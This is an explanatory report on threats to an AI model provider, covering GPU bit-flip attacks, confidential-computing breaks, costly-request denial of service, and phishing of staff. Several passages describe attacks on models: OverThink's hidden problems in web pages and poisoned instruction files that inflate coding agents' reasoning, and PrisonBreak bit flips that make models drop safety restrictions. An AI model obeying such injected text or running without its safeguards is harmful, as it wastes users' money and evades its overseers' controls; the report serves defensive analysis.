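The attacks published in 2026 have mostly aimed to take control of the machine rather than to reduce a model's accuracy. The Hacker News (2026) describes three from April: GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge. *GPUBreach* (2026) explains that its attacker flips bits in the page tables, which record where each program's data is in the card's memory. A program with a corrupted table can read and write anywhere in that memory, and GPUBreach then uses this access to take over the host computer. If a model is running on the card, the attacker can steal a copy of its real weights.

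GPUBreach still assumed that ECC was off. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, August 2026) showed that ECC is not enough to stop these attacks. Earlier attacks had divided their memory accesses equally between the rows next to the target and decoy rows meant to divert the memory's built-in protection. GPUThor concentrated on the rows next to the target and caused about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer.

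The larger number matters because ECC fails when two or three flips land in the same 16 bytes. If flips land at random, the number of such pairs grows with the square of the number of flips, so 7,000 times as many flips produce about 50 million times as many pairs. In the tested parts of the most vulnerable card, an RTX A5000, random placement would produce about 265 pairs. The researchers found 306, and two groups of three flips.

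With ECC on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each error stopped every program on the card, so hardware faults can also be used for denial of service. The researchers also used such errors to take over the host computer, after four days of preparation. For the takeover, they assumed the attacker had sole use of the card, as a customer renting a whole card would. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports a takeover with ECC on for all four cards in the study, but the researchers could turn ECC on only for the A6000.

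So many flips could also make subtler tampering practical. In *PrisonBreak*, which Lin and colleagues cite, Coalson and others made language models ignore their safety restrictions by flipping at most 25 chosen bits. An attacker with 16 weak bits per gigabyte would be lucky to find one in the right place, but finding several is much more plausible with 114,000. The GPUThor experiments did not attempt this. A provider would also be slower to notice a model that has lost only its restrictions than one that answers at random.

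Nvidia has widened its advice in a notice summarised by OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research. The company now recommends combining ECC with an IOMMU, a component that limits which parts of the host's memory a card can reach. It also recommends using data-centre products where security matters most, monitoring error counts, and reviewing who shares a card with whom. A driver update alone does not solve the problem. Google seems to have been less concerned about the earlier GPUBreach attack, for which it paid a $600 reward, according to heise online's *GPUBreach*.

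### Physical possession, a shared machine or a network connection

Hardware attacks differ most in how close the attacker has to get.

| Access | What it allows | Threat to a large data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Physical possession | Measuring emissions; inserting a device between processor and memory | Mainly from staff, intruders or the company that owns the building |
| A program on the same machine | Timing shared parts; Rowhammer | Real where customers share cards, small where one model fills whole servers |
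| A network connection only | Timing the answers | Very small at present |

Physical attacks are most realistic against products outside the provider's physical control. Anyone can buy a camera and take it apart at home. In a data centre, an attacker would have to get past guards and then measure chips that each run part of a much larger model for many customers at once. Horvath and colleagues expect their method to work on large GPUs too, with more probes and at greater cost, but they did not test this. Inserting a small device in a data centre is more practical than setting up a laboratory, and people who work there may have the few minutes it takes.

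Attacks by other customers on a shared machine are a serious risk for companies that rent part of an AI chip to run a small model. A frontier model is a poor target for these attacks because it fills the memory of many chips, leaving no room for another customer's program. Hostile code can still reach those chips through the provider's own staff or software, for instance in a software library.

The largest AI chips have some further protection because of their memory type. They use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), whereas the cards that had bit flips use GDDR6, which is common in workstations. Neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor caused any flips in HBM. This is only moderately reassuring, because the researchers had developed their read patterns on GDDR6. On the A6000, the number of known flips rose from eight to tens of thousands in a year, once the researchers understood the card's defences better.

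An attacker with only a network connection can measure how long answers take. That might give a rough idea of a model's size, but Larchfield processes requests in batches of 1,000, so each delay depends on what hundreds of other customers are doing. Lin and colleagues mention ThrowHammer, a Rowhammer attack over a network. It relied on network cards that let one computer use another's memory directly, and API customers don't have that access.

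### Keeping tenants apart and disguising the signals

A provider or cloud company can prevent customers from sharing memory. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides one card into partitions, each with its own section of memory. The GPUHammer attack cannot cross that boundary, because the attacker's memory rows have to be next to the victim's. Giving each customer a whole card is stricter but more expensive, since much of a card may then go unused.

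Partitions that stop tampering may still allow spying. *PAGE404* (2026) studies designs such as Nvidia's GH200, in which the hardware automatically moves data between the main processor's memory and the GPU's. It shows that an attacker can use these movements to observe programs on another partition of the same GPU, and even to learn something about a customer who is using only the main processor. Nvidia acknowledged the findings.

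Masking protects against an attacker who can measure the chip. The chip splits each secret number into random parts and calculates with each part separately. For example, it could handle a weight of 7 as 23 and −16 in one run and as −5 and 12 in the next. The emissions from either part alone then no longer correlate with the weight. Masking requires at least twice as many multiplications, so masking everything would cut Larchfield's output by half or more.

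Defenses with lower overhead make the attack harder but don't remove the leak. A chip can shuffle the order of its multiplications or insert meaningless ones, so that an attacker can't tell which weight it is using at a given moment. Horvath and colleagues also suggest starting each sum from the neuron's secret constant instead of from zero. The attacker then has to guess the constant and the first weight together, which with 16-bit numbers means up to 65,536 times as many candidates, while the chip does almost no extra work. Nvidia recommended that users of its boards prevent physical access, but this is little help to a company that sells the boards inside cameras, because its customers can physically access them.

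### Confidential computing

A provider that rents servers also has to guard against their owner, which could read the decrypted weights from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by encrypting the working memory too, with keys that the server's owner never receives. It also produces an attestation, a signed report of the hardware and software that the provider's program is running on.

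*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works for AI. The main processor runs a protected virtual machine, and the connections between processor and GPUs carry only encrypted data. The GPU releases its keys only after the attestations prove valid. Larchfield could check these attestations before sending its weights to a rented server. An attacker who can forge one could get Larchfield to send the weights to the wrong machine, and would have little need to break in.

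#### Attacks on trusted hardware since 2025

Several recent attacks make such forgeries possible.

| Attack | Access needed | Main result | Manufacturers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Physical access and control of the operating system | Stolen attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems | Out of scope; no fix planned |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | Control of the server's start-up software | Access to protected memory and forged reports on AMD systems | Firmware updates from AMD |
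| DDRop (September 2026) | Brief physical access and control of the server's software | Forged reports on Intel systems; more limited effects on AMD | Outside their threat models |

In the TEE.fail attack, the attacker places a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted traffic. Intel and AMD use deterministic memory encryption, so the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. An attacker can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them and gradually work out what they are. The parts cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek, and Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack takes three minutes. Two attacks from the month before, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory.

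The stolen keys also affect Nvidia's GPUs, even though the interposer is not attached to them, because Nvidia's system relies on the protected virtual machine on the Intel or AMD processor. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that attackers could use the keys to run AI workloads without any protection. The customer would still receive a report showing no problems.

The DDRop attack alters the data a program uses. Its interposer drops selected writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. Suppose a program lowers an account balance from 100 to 40 and the write never reaches memory. The processor still reads 100 and detects no error, because the old value is correctly encrypted. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) explain in *DDRop* that the memory encryption keeps data secret but cannot verify its freshness, meaning whether it is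 current. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing* lists protection against replayed data among the guarantees of this hardware, but DDRop shows that this protection is incomplete on Intel's and AMD's processors. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the interposer costs under $200 and a simple software patch cannot fix the flaw.

Fabricked needs no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric* explains that a malicious cloud company can change the software that starts the server, so that AMD's protection reports success even though it was never set up properly. The attack worked every time. AMD had always treated this start-up software as untrusted, so its protection was supposed to hold even if the software was malicious. AMD issued updates.

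Attestation can also fail when the hardware works as intended. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on a weakness in the protocol that links an attestation to an internet connection. A customer can check a genuine server and then send data to a different one without noticing. This is not a hardware attack by the test used here, because perfect hardware would not prevent it, but the customer could lose just as much as in a hardware attack.

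#### Whether physical attacks should count

Intel (2025) replied to TEE.fail that such physical attacks remain out of scope, and SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue mitigations. Both companies gave much the same answer to DDRop. There is a technical reason for this position. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that the manufacturers designed this encryption for large cloud workloads, and checking the freshness of every value would probably slow those down.

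Excluding physical attacks fits poorly with one of the main reasons customers buy confidential computing, which is to avoid having to trust the cloud company. That company can open the server and control its software. The exclusion matters more because a single dishonest technician could carry out an attack in a few minutes with a $200 part and no laboratory.

If the firmware is up to date, the technology still helps protect Larchfield's weights from other customers of the same cloud company, outsiders who have hacked the company's management software, and administrators who work remotely. It does not protect them from a cloud company that is willing to tamper with its own machines, or from a government that can compel the company to do so. If Larchfield considers such tampering likely, it has to keep the weights in a building where it controls who can touch the servers.

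## Denial of service against a model's API

A denial-of-service attack uses up a service's capacity to make it unavailable or ruinously expensive to run. Someone who only wants to stop Larchfield's service does not need physical access to its chips, because any customer can send them work through the API. Attackers can deny service in three ways.

| Form | What runs out | Who suffers first |
|---|---|---|
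| Flood of traffic | Network connections and the servers that check requests | All customers |
| Few but expensive requests | Time and memory on the accelerators | Customers who share them, and the provider |
| Budget exhaustion | One customer's money or quota | That customer |

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, thousands of devices send more traffic than the service can handle. The attacker may not need an account, because even rejecting a request uses some of the service's computing power. An attacker can also send requests that take a lot of computation to answer. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that a single well-formed request of ordinary size can trigger a disproportionate amount of calculation, so it often passes filters that check the number or size of requests.

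In the third form, budget exhaustion, the attacker makes a customer's own program use more tokens than the customer can afford. The provider's service keeps running, and the provider earns money from the attack. Kiribuchi and colleagues put inputs that waste computation in a category called "energy-latency" and match it with MITRE's "Cost Harvesting". That match suits budget exhaustion better than the second form, where the attacker may want to slow the service for other customers and not care about anyone's bill.

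### Why counting requests misjudges the load

A language model produces its output one token at a time, so a long answer occupies the chips for longer than a short one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as

C ≈ κ(Lᵢ + Lᵣ + Lₒ)

Here Lᵢ, Lᵣ and Lₒ are the numbers of input, reasoning and answer tokens, and κ is the cost per token. The customer chooses the input, but the other two numbers depend on what the model generates, so the provider does not know what a request will cost when it arrives.

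Larchfield can generate a million output tokens a second, so the number of requests per second that would use all its capacity is a million divided by the length of an answer in tokens, including hidden reasoning.

| Output tokens per request | Requests a second that fill the service |
|---|---|
| 500 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 50 |

No single request limit suits both the first row and the last. If every answer had 20,000 tokens, a limit of 2,000 requests a second would admit up to 40 times as much work as Larchfield can do. A limit of 50 requests a second would protect the service, but with 500-token answers it would leave 97.5 per cent of the capacity idle.

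The number of answers in progress is a better guide to load than the number of requests per second. If each answer appears at 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes 10 seconds and a 20,000-token answer takes 400 seconds. A service that is full at 2,000 short requests a second, or at 50 long ones, is working on 20,000 answers at once in both cases (2,000 × 10 or 50 × 400).

A small share of expensive requests can take a large share of the capacity. If a fraction *h* of requests each cost *r* times as much as an ordinary one, their share of the work is

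hr / (hr + 1 − h)

With *r* at 40, as in Larchfield's case, 1 per cent of requests take 29 per cent of the capacity and 10 per cent take 82 per cent. Whether anyone notices depends on the spare capacity. If ordinary customers already use 900,000 tokens a second, five 20,000-token requests a second use up the rest.

### Inputs that make a model work longer

Research on such inputs began with sponge examples, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2020 and published in final form in 2021. *The State of AI Ethics Report* (October 2020) explains that they exploit large differences in the time and energy needed to process inputs of the same size. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), sponge examples increased the energy use and delay of language models about 30-fold when the attacker could see inside the model. A single input also increased a commercial translation service's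 response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

Later attacks on translation models directly targeted output length. Gu and colleagues describe one, NMTSloth, that changed as little as one character of the input so that the model failed to stop generating text, which made it up to about 30 times slower. Such long outputs were possible because 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models allowed 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs.

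Reasoning models let attackers trigger much longer outputs, since these models may write thousands of tokens before answering. Liu and colleagues trained a model to write short puzzles in ordinary language that make other models reason for a long time. They tested ten models, and the table shows the average output length of four of them, including reasoning, for three kinds of prompt.

| Model | Short factual questions | Competition mathematics | Attack puzzles |
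|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
| Claude 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 791 | 18,136 | 21,538 |
| Average of all ten | 1,158 | 11,926 | 18,759 |

Liu and colleagues report that the puzzles produce six to seven times as many tokens as harmless requests, but the ratio varies widely with the type of harmless request. It is 16 for short factual questions and only 1.6 for competition mathematics. A student who submits a set of hard problems therefore puts a load on the service comparable to the attacker's, per request. This makes the attack hard to recognise, and any limit strict enough to stop it also affects the student.

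#### Extra work hidden in a web page

An attacker can also act through requests that other people send. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) used a form of prompt injection, hiding an irrelevant but laborious problem in material that an application reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page. The model solves the hidden problem in its reasoning and then answers the user's question about as accurately as before, so the user has little reason to suspect anything. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens without and with the attack.

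| Model | Questions answered from long web articles | Questions about short passages |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 (13×) | 160 → 7,440 (46×) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 (13×) | 160 → 6,120 (39×) |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 (6×) | 150 → 2,940 (20×) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 (6×) | 220 → 4,450 (20×) |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 (5×) | 140 → 2,870 (20×) |

o1 wrote about 7,000 reasoning tokens in both the 46-fold and the 13-fold case. The 46-fold increase is larger because it comes from an easier question, which normally takes fewer reasoning tokens. The number of tokens is therefore more useful than the factor for estimating the load on a service.

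Coding agents, which write and run programs on their own, were also affected. With poisoned instruction files, reasoning rose 2.8-fold in Claude Code, 4.3-fold in OpenAI's Codex and 12.7-fold in OpenCode running Kimi K2.6. The code from all three still passed every test.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. Under attack, Claude Fable 5 wrote about 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. These are total counts, so some of the increase may be because newer models reason for longer about everything.

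In a comparison by Kumar and colleagues, *ReasoningBomb* barely increased o1's reasoning when used in the setting of their own attack. This is probably because a model has to work on a puzzle that is the user's whole request but can ignore one it comes across while answering something else.

### Who pays for the extra tokens

An attacker who pays for every token would find it expensive to overload Larchfield. If a thousand tokens cost one cent, using all of its capacity costs $36,000 an hour. Liu and colleagues therefore concentrate on subscriptions, where the customer pays a fixed fee and the provider bears the cost of long answers. Suppose Larchfield sold a subscription with unlimited tokens for $20 a month. One subscriber could keep an answer running all month and receive 130 million tokens, worth about $1,300 at the API price. An attacker would need 20,000 such subscriptions to fill the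 service for a month, which would cost $400,000 instead of $26 million.

The company that runs the application pays for the extra output caused by hidden problems of the kind Kumar and colleagues studied. Suppose a shop's chatbot uses Larchfield's model to answer 100,000 questions a month at one cent each, or $1,000 in total. An attacker then plants such a problem in a web page that the chatbot reads for a tenth of the questions, which makes those answers 13 times as long. The shop's monthly bill rises to $2,200, and Larchfield sees only that the shop's usage has grown.

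#### Stolen API keys

A thief who only wants free computing can run up a similar bill with a stolen API key. Suppose the thief finds the shop's key in published code and uses it to run another chatbot at 1,000 tokens a second, which costs the shop $864 a day. A careful thief keeps usage low enough for the shop not to notice. If the thief uses up the shop's quota, the shop's own chatbot stops working, which is an unintended denial of service.

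The shop has to tell the two cases apart because they need different remedies. Cancelling the key stops the thief at once, but it doesn't stop the requests caused by the poisoned web page, because the shop's own program sends them and would keep sending them with a new key.

### The ChatGPT outage of November 2023

The best-documented outage that investigators attribute to an attack involved a flood of traffic. ChatGPT and OpenAI's API had partial outages on 7 November 2023 and a major outage of about 90 minutes the next day. According to *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI*, chief executive Sam Altman at first attributed the problems to high interest in newly announced features. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI later described "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack". A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility.

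In 2024, an American grand jury charged two Sudanese nationals. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleges that one of them or an accomplice attacked OpenAI's servers on those two days and caused "significant disruption" to ChatGPT. It also lists an attack on the address of xAI's API in January 2024.

The evidence goes beyond the group's own claim. Peterson's *Affidavit* describes an FBI investigation that obtained logs from the group's server. The logs recorded more than 35,000 attacks in about a year, and Peterson matched many of the group's claimed attacks to log entries. Peterson also found that people in Sudan led the group, although early reports described a suspected link to the Kremlin. The goal seems clear too, since the group threatened to continue unless OpenAI changed its chatbot's behaviour and dismissed its head of research.

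This group therefore very likely carried out an attack. But an indictment contains allegations, and a grand jury needs much less evidence than a trial jury. The evidence also doesn't show how much of the disruption came from the flood, since many people may have been trying the new features at the same time.

An outage alone is weak evidence of an attack. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports a count by the network-testing company Ookla of days when users reported more than ten times the usual number of problems with an AI service. The total for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot rose from six days in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. Legitimate demand can also overload a service. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* describes an outage that Anthropic explained with the phrase quoted in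 the title.

### Defences and what they cost long tasks

#### Traffic filtering

The main defence against floods is a filter in front of the service that drops traffic that looks like part of a flood, but it can also drop legitimate traffic. OpenAI (2026) reports that this happened during an outage on 23 July. A maintenance error at an infrastructure provider cut off traffic to one region. Shortly after the service had recovered, the provider's automatic DDoS protections started dropping traffic in other regions, and full recovery took another three hours. A dropped connection does little harm if the customer has asked a short question, but it can interrupt a task that has been running for an hour.

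Content filters do not reliably stop requests that take a lot of computation. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, a combined check of inputs and outputs caught only 1.6 per cent of the attack puzzles. A filter that is itself a language model can also be attacked. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that made such filters reason at length and use 13 to 63 times as many tokens.

An application that reads web pages can have another model rewrite them first. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, this removed the extra reasoning caused by a general-purpose hidden problem, but a problem tailored to the page still increased reasoning by half. The answers also became less accurate.

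#### Token-based quotas

Tokens per minute, which Anthropic limits for each customer, measure load better than the number of requests alone. But the length of an answer is unknown until the model finishes it. The server can reserve the maximum length that the customer's program allows and return the unused part later, but then a legitimate program that allows 32,000 tokens and usually needs 500 reaches its quota far too early. If the server instead counts tokens as the model produces them, a customer can start many long answers before the quota takes effect.

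Quotas also have to be generous to be useful. If Larchfield allows each account 60,000 tokens a minute, a thousand accounts can use all its capacity. If it divides that capacity equally among a million accounts, each gets 60 tokens a minute, too few for one ordinary answer.

#### Output caps

An output cap ends an answer when it reaches a set length. Gu and colleagues point out that a cap does not have to recognise an attack, so an attacker cannot evade it by disguising the attack better. It works even if the fault is in the weights, for example after an attacker has flipped a few bits so that the model never stops. Asking the model to be brief does not guarantee that it will stop. An output cap does not limit the computation needed to process a long prompt, so the provider needs a separate limit for that.

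Liu and colleagues simulated a server on which a tenth of the requests were attack puzzles.

| Maximum answer length (tokens) | Attackers' share of computing time | Fall in honest requests handled |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 27.4% | 28.5% |
| 8,000 | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| 16,000 | 57.2% | 44.7% |
| 32,000 | 64.3% | 49.8% |

The two percentages in each row would be the same if honest requests took equally long with and without the attack. They differ by up to 14.5 points, so the simulation gives only a rough estimate. It used just 100 honest questions and ten attack puzzles. The honest questions were also short and factual, which makes the attackers' share look larger than it would on a service with many long tasks.

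The lowest cap more than halves the attackers' share, but it would also cut off many answers to legitimate users. The ten models needed an average of 11,926 tokens for a competition mathematics problem, about three times the lowest cap. If the model reaches the cap during its hidden reasoning, the customer may pay without receiving an answer. A cap that rises with the difficulty of the task would be fairer, but the attack puzzles are designed to look difficult, so they could get a high cap too.

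#### Admission control

Admission control checks whether there is capacity for a request before the model starts processing it. Gu and colleagues describe PD3F, a system that schedules requests by their expected demand and stops excessive answers early. It increased the capacity available to users during an attack by up to 500 per cent.

A provider can also separate long tasks from short ones. If Larchfield reserves 15,000 of its 20,000 simultaneous answers for short requests, a burst of long ones cannot slow those down. The remaining 5,000 places can complete 12.5 answers a second if each answer is 20,000 tokens long. This protects most honest customers, but the few with long tasks then have to compete with the attacker for a smaller pool of places.

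#### Spending limits

A spending limit switches off a customer's service before a poisoned page, a stolen key or a programming mistake can run up a ruinous bill. If the shop sets a limit of $1,500 a month and the attack raises its bill to $2,200 a month, the chatbot stops after about 20 days. The shop then has an outage instead of a larger bill, and the outage may have been the attacker's aim. An agent halfway through a long task may also lose work the shop has already paid for. A warning well before the limit gives the shop time to find the cause.

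#### Load shedding

An overloaded service can drop some requests so that it can finish the others. Turning away new requests wastes the least work. If Larchfield stops a 20,000-token answer after 19,000 tokens, it throws away more than six minutes of work, and the customer will probably send the request again. Dropping the longest answers first would free up chips quickly, but it would fail the customers whose tasks are hardest to repeat.

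Shedding load may also leave very little of the service working. Gu and colleagues describe AESOP, an attack on systems in which one model's output determines how much work later models receive. In a realistic test with several defences, the attack left the system either processing almost nothing or discarding 96.7 per cent of its data.

None of these defences is enough alone. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker can stay within the limit at every stage and still overload the system as a whole, so a provider also has to track the total work each request causes.

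### Why a copier needs the service to stay up

Headlines sometimes describe extraction as if it were an attempt to bring a service down. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 users tried to launch "a huge attack on the chatbot", referring to the distillation campaign that OpenAI stopped in July. During the campaign's busiest two days, the operators sent 16,000 requests, about one every 11 seconds, which would not strain even a much smaller service.

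A distiller wants the model's answers, and an overloaded service delivers them late or not at all. Suppose a rival needs 10 million answers of 1,000 tokens each from Larchfield. If it spreads the requests over 30 days, they take up 0.4 per cent of Larchfield's capacity, and other customers notice nothing. If it sends them all within an hour, they require almost three times Larchfield's capacity. Most of the requests then fail or wait in a queue, and Larchfield's engineers start looking for the cause. Moonshot and DeepSeek had another reason to want Claude to stay available, because they were passing some of their own customers' requests to it.

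An attacker who wants to interrupt the service has no use for the answers and can discard them unread. For this purpose, a request that produces 20,000 tokens of nonsense works as well as one that produces a good proof. A distiller also wants long answers, but only if they are correct. The same rival could want both a copy and an outage, for instance to win over Larchfield's customers, but it would have to finish collecting the answers before bringing the service down.

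## Social engineering of staff, and whether a model can be its target

Social engineering is deceiving or pressuring people into giving access or information. For example, an attacker could talk one of Larchfield's engineers into handing over a password, without needing a flaw in the software or a probe near a chip.

### Who believes the lie

Insider theft can look much like social engineering afterwards, since in both cases the weights leave through an employee's account. But an engineer who copies Larchfield's weights to sell them to a rival already has permission to read them. The theft would succeed even if nobody on the staff believed a false story, so its route is the stored files. Bribery, which RAND lists as an attack vector, belongs with insider theft as long as the employee knows who is paying and for what. Blackmail does not, because the employee acts under pressure, so the perfect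 safeguard for people has to cover threats as well as false identities and false stories.

Distillers who open accounts under invented names also lie, but mostly to get past an automated check of names, payment cards and addresses, so more careful staff would not stop them. If a distiller posing as a made-up company persuaded a Larchfield salesperson over the phone to approve such an account, that would be social engineering.

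A fraudulent job applicant first deceives a recruiter, which is social engineering, and once hired uses employee access as an insider would.

### Phishing and false callers

In phishing, an attacker sends messages that appear to come from someone the recipient has reason to trust. In 2024 a suspected China-based group known as SweetSpecter posed as a ChatGPT user seeking customer support and emailed OpenAI's staff. According to Fortune (2024), the attachments contained malware that could have taken screenshots and copied data, but OpenAI said the attempt failed.

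ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* describes a more elaborate method from 2026. A group that the security company Proofpoint calls TA419 wrote to experts on AI policy under other people's names. In one case it posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at an American think tank for comments on the military use of Claude. Recipients who replied eventually reached a web page with a fake Microsoft login window. The page passed whatever they typed to Microsoft's real servers, which responded as usual, and the attackers could collect the password, the one-time code and the session cookie (a small file that keeps a browser logged in). A one-time code gives little protection against this method because the victim types it into the attackers' page while it is still valid. The targets worked outside the AI companies. ITPro gives no number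 of stolen accounts.

Attackers also phone employees, claim to be from the IT department and ask them to read back a sign-in code. *A Familiar Voice At The Castle Gate* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, describes such calls. The callers can fake the number on the display, and AI tools can clone a colleague's voice from a short recording. According to figures the article cites from the security company CrowdStrike, break-ins through voice phishing rose 134 per cent from 2024 to 2025, then doubled in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months. The article also cites Verizon's finding that, in simulated attacks, lures sent by text message or phone worked about 40 per cent more often than email. At that rate, if 10 per cent of Larchfield's staff would fall for an email, about 14 per cent would fall for a call.

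### Two suppliers of OpenAI

In November 2025 an attacker got into Mixpanel, a company that analysed the use of OpenAI's website for API customers. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack* reports that Mixpanel attributed the intrusion to "smishing" (phishing by text message). According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the exported data may have included customers' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account numbers. The attacker did not get conversations, passwords, API keys or payment details.

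The stolen data could be used for further deception, and OpenAI warned its customers about this. A message that gives the correct account number looks more genuine than one that begins "Dear customer". OpenAI received a copy of the data from Mixpanel on 25 November, about two weeks after Mixpanel had discovered the intrusion, so the attacker had time to use the data before OpenAI saw it. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

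The target in the second case was Jason Saayman, a volunteer and the lead maintainer of Axios, a free library that many programs use to send requests over the internet. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces his account. About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted him. The attackers invited him to a workspace on Slack, a messaging service, which had the company's branding and what he believes were fake profiles of its staff. They then held a video meeting that seemed to have several participants. A notice said that something on his computer was out of date, and the "update" he installed gave the attackers remote control of the computer.

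The attackers obtained his credentials for npm, a public collection of software packages, and used them to publish a malicious version of Axios on 31 March 2026. When users reported it, the attackers used his account to delete the reports. The first malicious version was available for just under three hours. The Hacker News (2026) attributes the deception to a North Korean group called UNC1069. According to Techzine, the group is after money and had previously attacked cryptocurrency companies.

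On the same day, an automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran the malicious version. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that this process signed the company's Mac programs and had access to the certificate that proves they are genuine. With the certificate, an attacker could have passed off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded from the timing that the attackers probably did not get it, but replaced it anyway. It found no evidence that they had reached customer data or the company's intellectual property.

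The attackers used social engineering on Saayman but reached OpenAI through a software dependency, without having to deceive anyone there. A perfect safeguard at either step would have stopped the attack. OpenAI blames its own configuration, which followed a movable label instead of a fixed version and set no minimum age for new packages, when a minimum of one day would have been enough.

### False applicants and false recruiters

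In April 2026 the US Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* described how North Korean workers used the stolen identities of at least 80 people to get remote jobs at more than 100 American companies. The employers sent laptops to addresses in the United States, where helpers kept them running in their homes, in what investigators call laptop farms. The helpers also connected the laptops to devices that let the workers control them from abroad.

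The scheme's main purpose was to earn wages for the North Korean government, and it brought in more than $5 million. But one participant also took technical files from a defence contractor in California that develops equipment that uses AI. Some of the files contained data under American export controls. The participant had access to the files from January to April 2024.

The scheme has many imitators or branches. The Korea Times' *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm* (2026) reports that 11 countries warned in July 2026 about such workers and the risk that they steal sensitive information. In a crackdown announced in October, American authorities searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas.

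Few applicants get as far as a job. Help Net Security's *Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data* (2026) reports that Material Security, a company that monitors other organisations' systems, counted 2,429 suspected false identities in a year. Of these, 1,100 reached an interview or a later stage, and 27, or one in 90, reached onboarding, when a new employee gets an offer letter, a background check or equipment. An applicant can try many employers at once, though, and 18 of the 27 were applying elsewhere at the same time.

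Deception in hiring can also come from the recruiter. ICIJ, an organisation of investigative journalists, reports that the security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have warned about Chinese intelligence officers who pose as recruiters. They build a relationship with a candidate and may pay for reports on subjects such as defence and trade. The method would also suit someone who wants to know how Larchfield trains its models, though the warning is not specifically about AI companies. An engineer who believes the reports are for a consulting firm is a victim of social engineering, but becomes an insider thief by continuing to write them after working out who the client is.

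### What phishing training achieves

Companies usually respond to these attacks by training their staff. Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested how well this works at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). They sent 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email a month for eight months, using ten different emails in all.

The medical centre randomly assigned the employees to five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked the link in an email landed on a training page. The page was either plain text or an interactive exercise, and either general or about that email. Members of the fifth group, the control group, who clicked saw only an ordinary error message.

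On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. After adjustment for differences such as the choice of email, training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5 per cent. For five of the emails, the table shows the share of recipients who clicked, with a simple average for the four trained groups.

| Subject of the email | No training (%) | Training (%) |
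|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Login account | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Document to sign | 11.1 | 10.0 |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4 | 18.3 |
| Vacation policy | 31.0 | 30.8 |

The attacker chooses the email, and that choice mattered far more than the training. An attacker also needs only one success. Suppose someone sends an email with a 10 per cent click rate to 20 of Larchfield's engineers, who decide independently. The chance of at least one click is 88 per cent. If training cuts the click rate to 8.3 per cent, the chance is still 82 per cent.

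The effect was small partly because people hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them. Another reason is that only those who click get trained, although the others are not safe either. Over the eight months, 56 per cent of all employees clicked at least once. Employees who completed an interactive exercise had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who were given an exercise but did not complete it. They may have been more careful to begin with, but completing the plain-text training was not associated with a similar improvement, which suggests that the exercise itself taught them something.

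The mandatory annual security course showed no benefit, as people who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before. The study counted clicks but not the passwords people entered afterwards, and hospital staff may differ from engineers. Still, it randomly assigned almost 20,000 people, which makes it much better evidence than the laboratory studies that first made training look effective, in which volunteers sometimes spent a quarter of an hour on the material.

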